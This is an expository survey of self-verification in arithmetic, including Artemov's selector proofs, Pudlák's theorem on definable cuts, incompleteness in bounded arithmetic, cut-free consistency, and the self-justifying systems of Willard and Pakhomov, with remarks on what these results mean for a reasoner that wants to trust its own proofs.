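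For consistency, the selector takes a derivation D, calculates the complexity of its formulas, and picks a partial truth definition that covers them. It then constructs a PA proof that every line of D is true, and hence that D does not contain 0 = 1. PA proves that this procedure works for every D. Gödel's theorem rules out a single truth definition for all derivations, but as Artemov points out, it doesn't rule out a separate one for each.

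He thinks the sentence Con(PA) is too strong to express consistency, because it fails only in structures where an infinite element counts as a proof of a contradiction. Real proofs are finite, so he considers such elements irrelevant to consistency.

Artemov's instances are much weaker than Pudlák's. Con_PA(1000) covers all proofs of up to 1,000 symbols, whereas each of Artemov's instances concerns a single derivation, and reading its last line shows whether it ends in a contradiction. His result is therefore interesting because of the general proof that the selector always works.

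### Replies to Artemov

The paper led to an exchange on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list in the spring of 2019. Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, objected that the argument cannot be carried out in PA as stated, because it needs a different truth predicate for each level of complexity and PA has no truth predicate with a variable level. On this account, Artemov offers only a proof schema. Heck is right that the argument cannot be turned into a proof of Con(PA) within PA. But the general part of a selector proof only has to establish that s(x) is a correctly formed derivation, which is a claim about codes and needs no truth predicate for all levels.

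Another participant objected that Artemov's principle would make Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, provable by elementary means. Artemov (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, replied that he had not yet stated a general principle that covered this case. His later definition covers it. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that for any property F that an algorithm can check for each number, T has a selector proof of F exactly when T proves "Con(T) → for all x, F(x)". PA therefore has a selector proof of Goldbach's conjecture only if PA together with Con(PA) proves the conjecture in the ordinary way, so the objection fails.

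The same theorem shows that a selector proof of consistency requires little. If F(x) is "x does not code a proof of a contradiction in T", the condition becomes Con(T) → Con(T), which every theory proves. The proof of the theorem also supplies a selector, using the same two cases by which T proves that every Con_T(n) is provable. The selector proves F(x) by calculation if x does not code a proof of a contradiction, and derives F(x) from the contradiction if it does.

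Artemov accepts that this selector meets the formal definition but denies that it proves consistency, because it would supply a fake proof of F(x) even if x did code a contradiction. Telling a genuine selector from a contrived one takes informal judgement, and Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, replies that logicians rely on the same kind of judgement when they reject Rosser's provable version of consistency. That is a reasonable defence of the practice among people, but it doesn't help a program that accepts whatever passes a formal check. Artemov's preferred selector also returns a formal proof of F(x) for every x, so if it received a derivation ending in 0 = 1, it would output a PA proof that the derivation does not contain 0 = 1.

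According to Gadsby, Freund and Pakhomov used a selector proof to show that if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when a weakened reflection principle is added. But Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). By Gadsby's theorem, such a proof would mean that PA + Con(PA) proves its own consistency in the ordinary sense.

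Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought that logicians had long known this kind of result. The history partly supports him, since Gadsby credits the consistency case of the theorem to a 1994 paper by Aleksandar Ignjatović.

The most important reply for a reasoner is Freund (2019), *Provability of Consistency*. Freund understands David Hilbert's programme for securing mathematics as chiefly about a form of reflection, for statements "for all x, φ(x)" in which each instance can be checked by calculation. Con(PA) implies that every such statement provable in PA is true, because if φ(y) failed for some y, PA would prove the failure by calculation and contradict the general theorem. Artemov's instances don't support this argument inside PA, because y might be an infinite element, and the instances would then not cover the derivation of the contradiction.

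Freund's point also weakens Artemov's claim about verifying programs. Suppose PA proves that a program returns 0 on every input. Traditionally, one also assumes that PA is consistent in order to conclude that the program really does return 0 on every input. Artemov holds that his result makes this assumption unnecessary. But he acknowledges that the value of a theory's proof of its own consistency depends on how much one already trusts the theory, and someone who trusts PA already accepts the conclusion about the program.

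Freund ended his message by pointing the list to Pudlák's polynomial-length proofs. These don't change the meaning of Con(PA), but unlike Artemov's scheme, they give a reasoner a single statement about all proofs up to a chosen length, and the length of its proof grows at a known rate as that bound increases.

### Committing to a policy once

Suppose a reasoner must choose a permanent rule today, such as accepting every sentence that it later proves in T. If the rule includes a maximum proof length N, Pudlák's construction gives a single proof of σ(N) that covers every proof the reasoner will ever accept under the rule. The reasoner need not know in advance which sentences those proofs will establish. It writes the proof of σ(N) once, at the start, and the length of that proof is polynomial in N.

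Without a maximum length, the reasoner needs "for all n, Con_T(n)", which neither result provides. A theory such as PA can prove that Pudlák's construction works for every n and that Artemov's selector works for every derivation, so the reasoner knows it will always be able to produce a certificate. As with the finite check, it would still need reflection to conclude that all the certified statements are true.

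The 2026 paper suggests that trust in infinitely many derivations can be reduced to checking one finite certificate, and that this removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. But Artemov's selector succeeds on every input, so running it on each new derivation before accepting it would never lead a reasoner to reject one. Reading the last line of the derivation takes less computation and would at least detect an explicit contradiction.

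The reasoner could instead raise its maximum proof length in stages, certifying each new limit before using it. If each limit is double the last and a certificate for limit n has c·n symbols, all the certificates together are at most twice as long as the final one. But the reasoner must also accept the certificates themselves. If its current limit is N, the certificate for 2N has 2cN symbols, which is within the current limit only if c is at most 1/2. The lower bound doesn't rule out certificates that short when N is large, but Pudlák's upper bound doesn't guarantee that they exist. Even if they do, the reasoner has to accept the first one without an earlier certificate covering proofs of that length.

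## How weak a theory the second incompleteness theorem still covers

A reasoner might also look for self-trust in a weaker theory, but since the 1970s logicians have shown that the second incompleteness theorem holds for theories much weaker than PA. A weak theory might still escape it, because the usual proofs of Gödel's and Löb's theorems need a theory that proves general facts about all its proofs, such as D2 and D3, and a weak theory may not prove them. The consistency of a weak theory is also a weaker statement than the consistency of a strong one, so it might be easier to prove. The exceptions to the second theorem depend as much on which proofs "consistency" covers as on the strength of the theory.

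### What weak theories prove to exist

Robinson arithmetic Q has no induction and proves very few general laws. As Heck explains in *Consistency and the Theory of Truth*, Q cannot even prove that no number is its own successor.

The theory IΔ₀ adds induction for bounded formulas, in which every quantifier has an explicit limit, as in "for all y < x". This is enough to prove the usual laws of addition and multiplication. But *First-Order Proof Theory of Arithmetic* (Buss 1998) presents a 1971 theorem of Rohit Parikh that limits what IΔ₀ can prove to exist. If IΔ₀ proves that for every x some y satisfies a given bounded formula, then it also proves that such a y exists below some fixed polynomial in x. Since 2^x outgrows every polynomial, IΔ₀ cannot prove that 2^x exists for every x, although it can express "y = 2^x" with a bounded formula.

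Polynomial growth is too slow for reasoning about proofs. Suppose a formula and a term each have a code of 1,000 binary digits. Substituting the term for a variable that occurs many times in the formula can multiply the two lengths, producing a code of up to about a million digits. The product of the two codes has at most 2,000 digits, and the fifth power of either code has at most 5,000. In general, a polynomial increases the number of digits by at most a constant factor. The "smash" function, x # y = 2^(|x|·|y|), where |x| is the number of binary digits of x, grows fast enough. The axiom Ω₁ states that a function with the same rate of growth, roughly x^(log x), is always defined.

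Buss's theory S^1_2 includes smash among its basic operations, and *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) places it between Q and PA. Induction in S^1_2 applies to NP properties, and only up to the length of a number. From A(0) and "A(x) implies A(x + 1)", the theory concludes that A(|x|) holds for every x, where |x| is the number of binary digits in x. The functions with NP definitions that S^1_2 can prove total are exactly those computable in polynomial time. *Proof complexity and arithmetic* describes how proofs in bounded arithmetic translate into propositional proofs of polynomial length.

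| Theory | Axioms | Functions it proves total |
|---|---|---|
| Q | seven basic axioms, no induction | addition and multiplication |
| IΔ₀ | Q and induction for bounded formulas | growth up to a fixed power of x |
| IΔ₀ + Ω₁ | IΔ₀ and the axiom Ω₁ | growth like x^(log x), which can be repeated a fixed number of times |
| S^1_2 | smash and limited induction for NP properties | functions computable in polynomial time |
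| IΔ₀ + Exp | IΔ₀ and the axiom that 2^x always exists | growth up to any fixed number of nested exponentials |
| IΣ₁ | Q and induction for formulas "there is a y such that …" | all primitive recursive functions, including a tower of x exponentials |

### A proof with no first mistake

Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved in 1976 that Q does not prove its own consistency. They could not adapt Gödel's argument to a theory this weak, so they used a different method. Visser's *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (2026) restates their result for a toy theory with only two sentences, ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥. Its one axiom is ⊥ → ⊥, and its one rule is modus ponens, which derives ⊥ from ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥. The toy theory is consistent, because a proof can reach ⊥ only if ⊥ has already appeared. Yet PA⁻, which adds the usual algebraic laws to Q but has no induction, cannot prove this. Q is weaker, so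 it cannot prove this either, and therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

The proof constructs a structure that satisfies PA⁻ and has an infinite element coding a sequence that starts with endless copies of the axiom ⊥ → ⊥ and ends with an endless row of ⊥. This row has a last member but no first. Each ⊥ follows by modus ponens from an earlier ⊥ and a copy of the axiom, so every line obeys the rules. Induction would guarantee a first ⊥, which would break the rules, so the structure cannot satisfy PA.

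Bezboruah and Shepherdson's result depends on how numbers code sequences. Visser proves a version for a different code, which represents sequences as products of 2 × 2 matrices. He starts with a structure in which all true sentences of arithmetic hold and takes a sequence of *a* copies of the axiom followed by *b* copies of ⊥, where *a* and *b* are infinite. This sequence is not a proof, because nothing justifies its first ⊥. He then removes elements from the structure so that the whole sequence remains but the part consisting of just the copies of the axiom does not. The first ⊥ then no longer counts as an occurrence in the sequence, and the rest counts as a proof.

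A universal sentence states that some quantifier-free formula holds for all numbers, for example that no two positive cubes add up to a cube. The smaller structure satisfies every true universal sentence, so adding all of them to PA⁻ would still not let it prove the toy theory consistent.

Georg Kreisel objected that these results are not really about consistency. In his view, a formula expresses provability in a theory only if the theory proves basic facts about the formula, such as the derivability conditions. Q does not prove these conditions. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted the objection and presented their theorem as a technical challenge. Visser rejects it because we can take Q's sentences to be about the ordinary numbers, however little Q proves about them. Similarly, when mathematicians ask whether a theorem can be proved without the axiom of choice, they don't think the theorem's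 meaning changes when they drop the axiom.

Visser is right about what the sentence means. But Kreisel's objection matters to a reasoner that wants to use its consistency statement, since the statement is of little use without basic facts about how proofs combine. Pavel Pudlák's later argument largely avoids the dispute by showing that Q can prove these facts for a smaller range of numbers.

### Recovering Gödel's argument on a definable cut

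S^1_2 is strong enough for Gödel's original argument. Beckmann and Yamagata (2022), in *On proving consistency of equational theories in Bounded Arithmetic*, credit Buss with formalising the necessary constructions in S^1_2. Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris formalised them in IΔ₀ + Ω₁. The second incompleteness theorem therefore holds for S^1_2 and for every consistent extension of it whose axioms an algorithm can recognise.

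Q is too weak for this, but it can define a cut on which the axioms of S^1_2 hold. Robert Solovay's method replaces a cut with a shorter one that has better properties. Given a cut I, let J contain those x for which z + x is in I whenever z is in I. If x and y are in J and z is in I, then z + x is in I, and so is (z + x) + y, which equals z + (x + y). So x + y is in J, and J is closed under addition even if I is not.

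The last step uses the associative law, which Q cannot prove for all numbers, so the construction first restricts I to numbers for which it holds. Further shortening makes the cut closed under multiplication and then under smash. Eventually Q proves every axiom of S^1_2 for the numbers in the cut. Logicians say that Q *interprets* S^1_2.

Pudlák used this method in 1985 to extend the second theorem:

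**Theorem (Pudlák).** Let T be a consistent theory that contains Q and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise, and let K be a definable cut in T. Then T does not prove "no number in K codes a proof of a contradiction in T".

A result of this kind can already be proved from the lower bound on the length of finite consistency proofs, but the argument below needs no length estimates.

1. Suppose T proves the statement about K. Shorten K to a cut J on which the axioms of S^1_2 hold. Since J lies inside K, T also proves that no number in J codes a proof of a contradiction in T.
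2. Let W be the theory S^1_2 + Con(T). T proves every axiom of W for the numbers in J, so any proof in W can be translated into a proof in T about those numbers.
3. The translation lengthens proofs only polynomially, so S^1_2 is strong enough to describe it and show that it works. W therefore proves that if W were inconsistent, T would be inconsistent too.
4. W has Con(T) as an axiom, so W proves its own consistency. By the second theorem for extensions of S^1_2, W is inconsistent.
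5. Translating W's contradiction into T gives a contradiction in T, but we assumed that T is consistent.

A consistent T cannot prove itself consistent even on a short cut, where fewer codes count as proofs, because every cut contains a still shorter one on which Gödel's argument works. Unlike Con_T(n), a consistency statement for even a very short cut covers every proof anyone could write down, because every cut contains all the ordinary numbers.

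Visser points out that Pudlák's argument also gives Löb's theorem for Q. Suppose Q proves □φ → φ, where □ means provability in Q. Then Q + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, and this remains true on the cut where S^1_2 holds. On that cut, ¬□φ implies that Q + ¬φ is consistent, because a contradiction from ¬φ would yield a proof of φ. So Q + ¬φ proves its own consistency on a cut. By Pudlák's theorem, Q + ¬φ is then inconsistent, so Q proves φ. An agent that reasons in Q therefore still faces the Löbian obstacle.

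Pudlák's method does not extend to every theory weaker than Q. One exception is the theory R, which consists mainly of facts about particular numbers, such as the sum and product of each pair. Bezboruah and Shepherdson's theorem shows that R does not prove its own consistency, but R does interpret R + Con(R) if we write the consistency sentence in a suitable form. Pudlák's theorem implies that no consistent theory T containing Q interprets T + Con(T).

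### Exponentiation does not suffice to prove Q consistent

Wilkie and Paris showed in *On the scheme of induction for bounded arithmetic formulas* (1987) that even IΔ₀ + Exp, which is stronger than Q, is too weak to prove that Q is consistent.

We can derive this from Pudlák's theorem. Suppose IΔ₀ + Exp proves that no x codes a contradiction in Q. By a version of Parikh's theorem, the proof needs only some fixed number k of nested exponentials. IΔ₀ therefore proves the same for every x that can be exponentiated k times in a row.

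Q has a cut I on which IΔ₀ holds. The numbers x for which 2^x is in I also form a cut, once suitably shortened, because 2^(x+1) is only twice 2^x. Repeating this k times gives a cut whose members can each be exponentiated k times without leaving I. Q then proves that no number in this last cut codes a contradiction in Q, but by Pudlák's theorem Q cannot prove this.

Each round needs a shorter cut than the one before. No single cut in Q makes exponentiation always defined, and Heck reports that no other interpretation in Q does either.

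According to Heck, IΔ₀ plus the axiom that a tower of x exponentials exists for every x proves the consistency sentence of IΔ₀, and hence that of Q. This doesn't contradict the second incompleteness theorem, because the theory with the added axiom is stronger than IΔ₀.

### Consistency with and without the cut rule

Towers of exponentials matter here because a proof can grow that much when it is rewritten without the cut rule, which is the rule for using lemmas and is unrelated to definable cuts. A theory is cut-free consistent if no proof without this rule ends in a contradiction. A strong theory can prove that this is equivalent to ordinary consistency, because it can prove that any proof can be rewritten without cuts. In a weak theory, the rewritten proof may be too long for the theory to prove that it exists.

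Pudlák gives an example in which the increase in length is easy to see. Suppose a property I holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. The task is to prove that I holds of a tower of n exponentials, whose first values are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. An ordinary proof can use Solovay's method to construct a chain of definable cuts as lemmas, where each cut contains 2^x for every x in the next. The length of this proof is polynomial in n. A cut-free proof must apply the step from x to x + 1 separately for each number below the target, so it needs at least 65,536 lines for n = 5 and at least 2^65,536 for n = 6.

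Ordinary consistency implies cut-free consistency, since every cut-free proof is also an ordinary proof. The converse requires rewriting proofs without cuts. Buss counts a fragment of arithmetic as strong if it can prove that this rewriting always works, and as weak otherwise. In practice, a fragment can prove this exactly when it can prove that a tower of x exponentials exists for every x.

IΔ₀ + Exp proves that IΔ₀ is cut-free consistent, but it is too weak to prove even that Q is consistent in the ordinary sense. Cut-free consistency is easier to prove because every formula in a cut-free proof is part of an axiom or of the conclusion, apart from changes of terms, so a truth definition for formulas of limited complexity can cover all the proofs at once.

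Tableau proofs and Herbrand proofs are closely related to cut-free proofs. A tableau proof assumes that the conclusion is false and breaks formulas into parts until every case contains a contradiction. A Herbrand proof replaces quantifiers with particular instances and shows that finitely many of these contradict each other by propositional logic alone. Translating a proof from one kind to another can lengthen it by as much as a few nested exponentials. Even tableau consistency and Herbrand consistency may therefore differ in a theory that cannot prove exponentiation total.

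### Cut-free incompleteness in weak theories

Paris and Wilkie proposed cut-free consistency as a way to separate IΔ₀ from IΔ₀ + Exp. IΔ₀ + Exp proves that IΔ₀ is cut-free consistent, so showing that IΔ₀ does not prove this would separate the two theories. This is harder than the usual second theorem, because both the theory and the consistency statement are weaker. *Herbrand Consistency of Some Finite Fragments of Bounded Arithmetical Theories* (2011), by Saeed Salehi, describes the problem as a double generalisation of Gödel's theorem.

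Zofia Adamowicz proved in the 1990s that IΔ₀ + Ω₁ does not prove its own tableau consistency, which was the first such result in bounded arithmetic, according to Salehi's *Herbrand Consistency of Some Arithmetical Theories* (2010). Dan Willard extended the tableau version of the second theorem to IΔ₀, as he recounts in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011). His own systems that prove their consistency avoid these theorems because they contain even less arithmetic.

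Salehi proved a corresponding result for Herbrand consistency in *Separating Bounded Arithmetics by Herbrand Consistency* (2010). Even with all the axioms Ω₁, Ω₂, Ω₃ and so on added, IΔ₀ does not prove the Herbrand consistency of IΔ₀ alone. Each of these axioms states that a particular function is defined for every input. The functions grow faster along the series, but all of them grow more slowly than 2^x.

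The argument uses a method Adamowicz introduced for replacing a number that satisfies a formula with a much smaller one. Let S be IΔ₀ with one of the Ω axioms, let I be a certain cut, and let J contain the logarithms of the numbers in I. Suppose S proves the Herbrand consistency of IΔ₀. Salehi shows that, for any bounded formula, if S is consistent with some number in I satisfying it, then S is also consistent with some number in J satisfying it. But there is a bounded formula for which S is consistent with a number in I satisfying it, yet proves that no number in J does. So S does not prove the Herbrand consistency of IΔ₀.

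In 2010, Salehi still listed the cut-free version of the second theorem as an open problem for Q and for extensions of Q that are not too strong. Even a reasoner that proved its own cut-free consistency could conclude only that its proofs without lemmas were free of contradictions. It could not infer the same about its ordinary, much shorter proofs.

### Equational theories that bounded arithmetic proves consistent

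S^1_2 can prove the consistency of some theories with very limited logic, including some pure equational theories. In a pure equational theory, every line of a proof is an equation between terms. The axioms define functions such as addition by recursion, and the rules only allow steps such as swapping the two sides, joining two equations or substituting a term for a variable. The theory has no quantifiers, no "if … then" and no induction. An example is Stephen Cook's theory PV without its induction rule. PV has symbols for all functions computable in polynomial time.

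In 2002 Arnold Beckmann proved, in S^1_2, the consistency of theories of this kind without the substitution rule.

Yamagata's *Consistency proof of a fragment of PV with substitution in bounded arithmetic* (2014) allowed substitution but needed S^2_2, the next theory after S^1_2 in Buss's hierarchy. In 2022, Beckmann and Yamagata showed that S^1_2 is enough even with substitution.

Beckmann and Yamagata prove consistency in S^1_2 by giving terms approximate values, in which a star stands for unknown leading digits. For example, *01 represents any binary string that ends in 01. The obvious proof would instead calculate the exact value of every term and check that each rule preserves equality, but a short term may have a value too large for S^1_2 to prove that it exists. Beckmann and Yamagata show in S^1_2 that a proof needs only approximations of manageable size and that its equations respect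 them. A proof of 0 = 1 is then impossible, because the two sides have different last digits.

Buss and Aleksandar Ignjatović had proved that S^1_2 cannot prove the consistency of a similar theory, also based on PV without induction but with propositional logic, inequalities and additional axioms. Because of these differences, Yamagata's 2014 result did not show that S^2_2 is stronger than S^1_2, although it seemed to. Showing that would have settled part of a major open problem. The 2022 proof confirms that the purely equational theory does not separate S^1_2 from S^2_2.

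So a reasoner that uses S^1_2 can prove that a system for calculating with polynomial-time functions will never derive 0 = 1. It cannot prove the same about Q, which has symbols only for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, but whose proofs can use quantifiers and propositional logic.

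## Axiom systems that prove their own consistency

Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, looked for systems just outside the scope of Pudlák's theorem. They contain many more facts about numbers than Q does, but they don't prove that every two numbers have a product. Some of them prove their own consistency. Willard published the first in 1993 and gave detailed constructions in the paper *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001).

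Willard calls a system self-justifying if it proves a sentence expressing its own consistency and is in fact consistent. The first condition is easy to meet, because a fixed-point theorem due to Stephen Kleene, closely related to the diagonal lemma, lets us add to any theory an axiom equivalent to "no contradiction follows from these axioms, this one included". But the resulting theory is usually inconsistent. For example, if we add such an axiom to PA, the new theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Willard sought theories that stay consistent when we add the axiom.

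### Subtraction and division as basic functions

A function symbol always has a value, so a theory with a multiplication symbol already assumes that every product exists. Willard instead uses functions whose values never exceed their largest input. The main ones are subtraction, which stops at 0, and division, which rounds down.

Addition and multiplication then become relations between three numbers. "x + y = z" means that z is at least x and z − x = y. If x and y are not 0, "x·y = z" means that z/x = y and (z − 1)/x < y, where division rounds down. For example, 3·4 = 12 because 12/3 is 4 and 11/3 rounds down to 3. The commutative law becomes "if x·y = z, then y·x = z", which doesn't assume that x and y have a product.

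Willard's system IS(A) starts from a theory A, such as PA, and has four groups of axioms:

1. Axioms that give every number a name and fix its value.
2. Basic laws for the functions, and an axiom that every two numbers have a sum.
3. For each Π₁ sentence Φ, the axiom "for all y, if y codes a proof of Φ in A, then Φ".
4. The axiom "no y codes a tableau proof of 0 = 1 from IS(A)", where IS(A) includes this axiom.

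A Π₁ sentence has the form "for all x, φ(x)", where each instance φ(x) can be checked by calculation. The third group translates Φ into A's language before referring to proofs of it. The fourth group concerns tableau proofs, which have no cut rule.

The third group gives IS(PA) all the Π₁ theorems of PA in translated form. If PA proves Φ, IS(PA) can verify the proof by calculation and then derive Φ. Willard does not list the theorems themselves as axioms, because a bounded formula must decide whether a sentence is an axiom, and no bounded formula can decide whether PA proves a given sentence. When Φ is 0 = 1, the third group implies that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, so IS(PA) assumes the consistency of PA as well as its own.

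This version has infinitely many axioms. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, reduced such systems to finitely many.

### Why IS(A) stays consistent

Willard proved that if A is a consistent extension of PA that meets a mild condition on how formulas express its proofs, then IS(A) is consistent. His argument uses a smallest counterexample.

1. Suppose IS(A) is inconsistent, and let y be the smallest number that codes a tableau proof of 0 = 1.
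2. This proof is a tree that starts from 0 ≠ 1. Follow one branch downwards, give each new name on it a definite number as its value, and choose a true side wherever the tree splits.
3. The constants in the proof are smaller than √y. Only the axiom about sums can introduce a larger number, and each use of it at most doubles the largest value so far. Since y has only about log₂ y binary digits, the proof has room for fewer than (log₂ y)/3 uses. All values on the branch therefore stay below √y · y^(1/3), which is y^(5/6).
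4. The consistency axiom is true of all numbers below y, because y is the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1. The other axioms are true of all numbers. The axiom about sums can fail if we consider only numbers below y, but the particular sums on the branch all exist.
5. The branch therefore never contains both a sentence and its negation. But every branch of a tableau proof must contain such a pair, so y does not code a proof.

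Suppose y has 600 binary digits. The constants are then below 2^300, and the branch doubles fewer than 200 times, so every value stays below 2^500. If the system also had an axiom that every two numbers have a product, the branch could start with 2 and square it ten times, reaching 2^1024. The proof could then apply the consistency axiom to y itself, where the axiom is false, so step 4 would fail.

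Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, explains the exception by the difference in growth between repeated doubling and repeated squaring. Doubling n times gives a number with about n binary digits, too few to code the steps that produced it. Squaring n times gives a number with about 2^n digits, which is more than enough to code the steps.

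The consistency of IS(PA) depends on that of PA. For a later version of the system, Willard notes that PA can prove "if PA is consistent, so is the self-verifying system", but cannot prove that either one is consistent. Anyone who already believes that PA is consistent can conclude that the self-verifying system is too.

### Where Gödel's argument fails

Arithmetic weakened in this way still has a Gödel sentence. Willard shows that any theory T with PA's translated Π₁ theorems proves G ↔ ¬□G for a suitable sentence G. The difficult step is proving Con(T) → G inside T, which requires turning any proof of G into a proof of a contradiction. If y codes the proof of G, the proof of the contradiction has a much larger code z. A theory that proves too few functions total cannot prove from the existence of y that z exists.

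Whether a system can prove its own consistency also depends on its proof calculus. A Hilbert-style proof is a list of lines in which any sentence already proved can serve as a lemma. Tableau proofs have no lemmas, so D2, the derivability condition for combining proofs, may require functions that grow faster than any the theory proves total.

### Which systems can verify themselves

A consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency under Hilbert-style proofs if it proves that every number has a successor and also proves a certain finite set of Π₁ facts about subtraction and division. Robert Solovay described this result to Willard in 1994 but did not publish it, and Willard included a proof in the 2001 paper.

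The theory need not prove that sums always exist. The numbers v for which every sum u + v exists include 0, and if they include v, they include v + 1, because u + (v + 1) is the successor of u + v. They therefore form a definable cut. The shortening method behind Pudlák's theorem then produces a smaller cut on which Gödel's argument works.

Willard's system ISREF(A) avoids this by omitting the axiom about sums, so it does not prove that every number has a successor. Instead of a single consistency axiom, it has an axiom for each sentence Ψ. The axiom states that if a Hilbert-style proof of Ψ contains only constants below x, then Ψ is true when its unbounded quantifiers range over numbers below x. The axiom for 0 = 1 implies that the system is consistent.

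The consistency proof for ISREF(A) is shorter than the one for IS(A). If the system were inconsistent, one of these new axioms would be false. There would then be a smallest x for which one fails, meaning that some Ψ has a proof with constants below x but is false in the set {0, …, x − 1}. This set is closed under the basic functions, so the Π₁ axioms in the other groups remain true in it. The proof of Ψ must therefore use a new axiom that is false in the set, which gives a counterexample smaller than x. An axiom that every number has a successor would invalidate the argument, because x − 1 has no successor in the set.

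The table shows when a consistent system can prove its own consistency. "Possible" means that some systems can. The negative results assume the usual basic laws of arithmetic.

| Operations the system proves total | Hilbert-style consistency | Tableau consistency |
|---|---|---|
| none, not even successor | possible | possible |
| successor | impossible (Solovay) | possible |
| successor and addition | impossible (Solovay) | possible |
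| successor, addition and multiplication | impossible (Pudlák) | impossible for natural systems (Willard) |

For the last entry, Willard strengthened earlier results of Adamowicz and Zbierski. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* describes an exception for Herbrand proofs, in unusual systems that prove multiplication is total and still prove their own Herbrand consistency, though not their tableau consistency. In these systems, the totality of multiplication is a theorem, not an axiom. A Herbrand proof can use only axioms as intermediate steps, so it cannot be shortened by using that theorem.

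Willard also looked for a stronger system in the first row. *On How the Introducing of a New θ Function Symbol* (2016) proposes a new function that would generate all the natural numbers without making successor total. Its claim to Hilbert-style self-verification depends on an unproved conjecture.

### The law of excluded middle

Willard's 2020 paper gives a case in which proof length alone determines whether a system is consistent. In ordinary tableau logic, the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", is a theorem for every φ. Letting proofs use it as an axiom therefore changes how long they are, but not which theorems they can prove. However, if the system also has an axiom asserting its own consistency under this extended calculus, the system becomes inconsistent.

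The extra axioms allow proofs to use lemmas. Suppose we have proofs of φ and φ → ψ and want a proof of ψ. The tableau starts with ¬ψ, adds φ ∨ ¬φ and splits into two branches. The proof of φ → ψ closes the branch with φ, and the proof of φ closes the branch with ¬φ. The new proof is about as long as the two old ones together, so the argument behind Solovay's theorem works again.

Willard could allow excluded middle as an axiom for sentences with only bounded quantifiers. If it is an axiom for Π₂ sentences, which have the form "for all x there is a y such that …", the incompleteness theorem applies again. Willard conjectured that it could also be allowed for Π₁ sentences but had no proof.

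### Self-verification without full reflection

In PA, Con(PA) implies □Φ → Φ for every Π₁ sentence Φ. Self-verifying systems are too weak to derive this from their own consistency. Willard proved that no consistent theory T that proves the translations of PA's Π₁ theorems also proves □Φ → Φ for every Π₁ sentence Φ. This holds even if T does not prove that successor is total, and for any sound and complete proof calculus in which a bounded formula can check proofs.

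The argument again uses Gödel's sentence G. If T proves □G → G and G ↔ ¬□G, it proves G, because G follows whether or not □G holds. T can then check the proof of G by calculation, so it also proves □G and therefore ¬G, a contradiction. The argument does not require T to prove general facts about combining proofs, so weakening T's arithmetic does not prevent the contradiction, and a self-verifying reasoner still faces the Löbian obstacle.

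Willard's stronger systems have a restricted form of reflection, the tangibility reflection principle. Suppose Φ is the Π₁ sentence "for all x, φ(x)". In one version with tableau proofs, the system proves that if Φ is provable, then φ(x) holds for every x small enough that the fifth power of x + 1 exists. Every ordinary number n meets this condition, so the system proves □Φ → φ(n) for every such n, whereas PA proves it only when it can already prove φ(n).

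This is useful to a reasoner applying a general theorem to particular numbers, since one principle covers all of them without a separate search. The principle can hardly be strengthened. ISREF(A) proves that if y codes a proof of Φ, then φ(x) holds for all x up to y − 1. Willard's theorem implies that essentially no consistent system can prove, for every Φ, the same statement with the bound y − 1 raised to y.

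### A set theory without a self-referring axiom

Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, objects that Willard's theories are "not completely natural", because writing some of their axioms requires the diagonal lemma. Pakhomov's theory H_<ω proves its own Hilbert-style consistency from ordinary-looking axioms about sets.

One axiom makes sets with the same members equal. Others let us form the set of all members of a given set that satisfy a formula. Another describes a function that takes each set to the lowest level that includes it in the usual hierarchy of sets. For each number n, a separate axiom states that n exists as a set. No axiom states that every number has a successor, so any finite group of the axioms is true in some finite structure.

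This suggests a consistency proof. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many axioms, all of which would be true in some finite structure. The contradiction would then also be true in that structure, which is impossible. But for a proof with code p, the size of the structure may be a tower of about p exponentials, which is too large for a weak theory to prove that such a structure exists for every p.

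Pakhomov first solves this problem for a version of the theory with higher-order logic. That version proves a Π₁ sentence exactly when IΔ₀ + Exp (also called elementary arithmetic) proves the sentence for all x for which a tower of x exponentials exists. IΔ₀ + Exp therefore needs to rule out only contradictions with codes p for which the tower of p exponentials, and hence the finite structure, exists.

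### Objections and Willard's replies

Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, acknowledges that the tableau systems use an inefficient proof calculus, do not prove that multiplication is total, and include their own consistency as an axiom.

On the last point, Willard replies that he aimed to find systems that can assume their own consistency without contradiction, which most theories cannot do, rather than to prove consistency in the most demanding sense. *A Detailed Examination* compares the assumption to an instinctive faith in one's own reasoning and accepts that this is less than a proof. The reply is partly fair, since showing that IS(A) is consistent takes real work. But that proof is carried out in a stronger theory, and the axiom gives no evidence to a reasoner that doubts the system. Pakhomov's result shows that self-verification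 doesn't require an axiom of this kind, though H_<ω lacks a total successor function.

The inefficient calculus is harder to defend, and Willard calls it a daunting challenge. Adding excluded middle for sentences with bounded quantifiers recovers some of the lost efficiency. An earlier system of Willard's also lets proofs use Π₁ sentences and their negations as lemmas. Neither change allows lemmas of every complexity, as ordinary mathematical proofs do.

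Willard points out that the systems can prove, for any fixed k, that any two numbers below 2^k have a product. In Willard's view, practical problems do not need short proofs that numbers such as 2^(2^100) exist. This is reasonable for a reasoner that works with numbers of limited size, but it doesn't help with general claims about programs. For example, a proof that the school method of multiplication always finishes with an answer would also prove that every product exists. A system that verifies its own tableau consistency therefore generally cannot prove that the method always finishes, even though it can carry out any particular multiplication.

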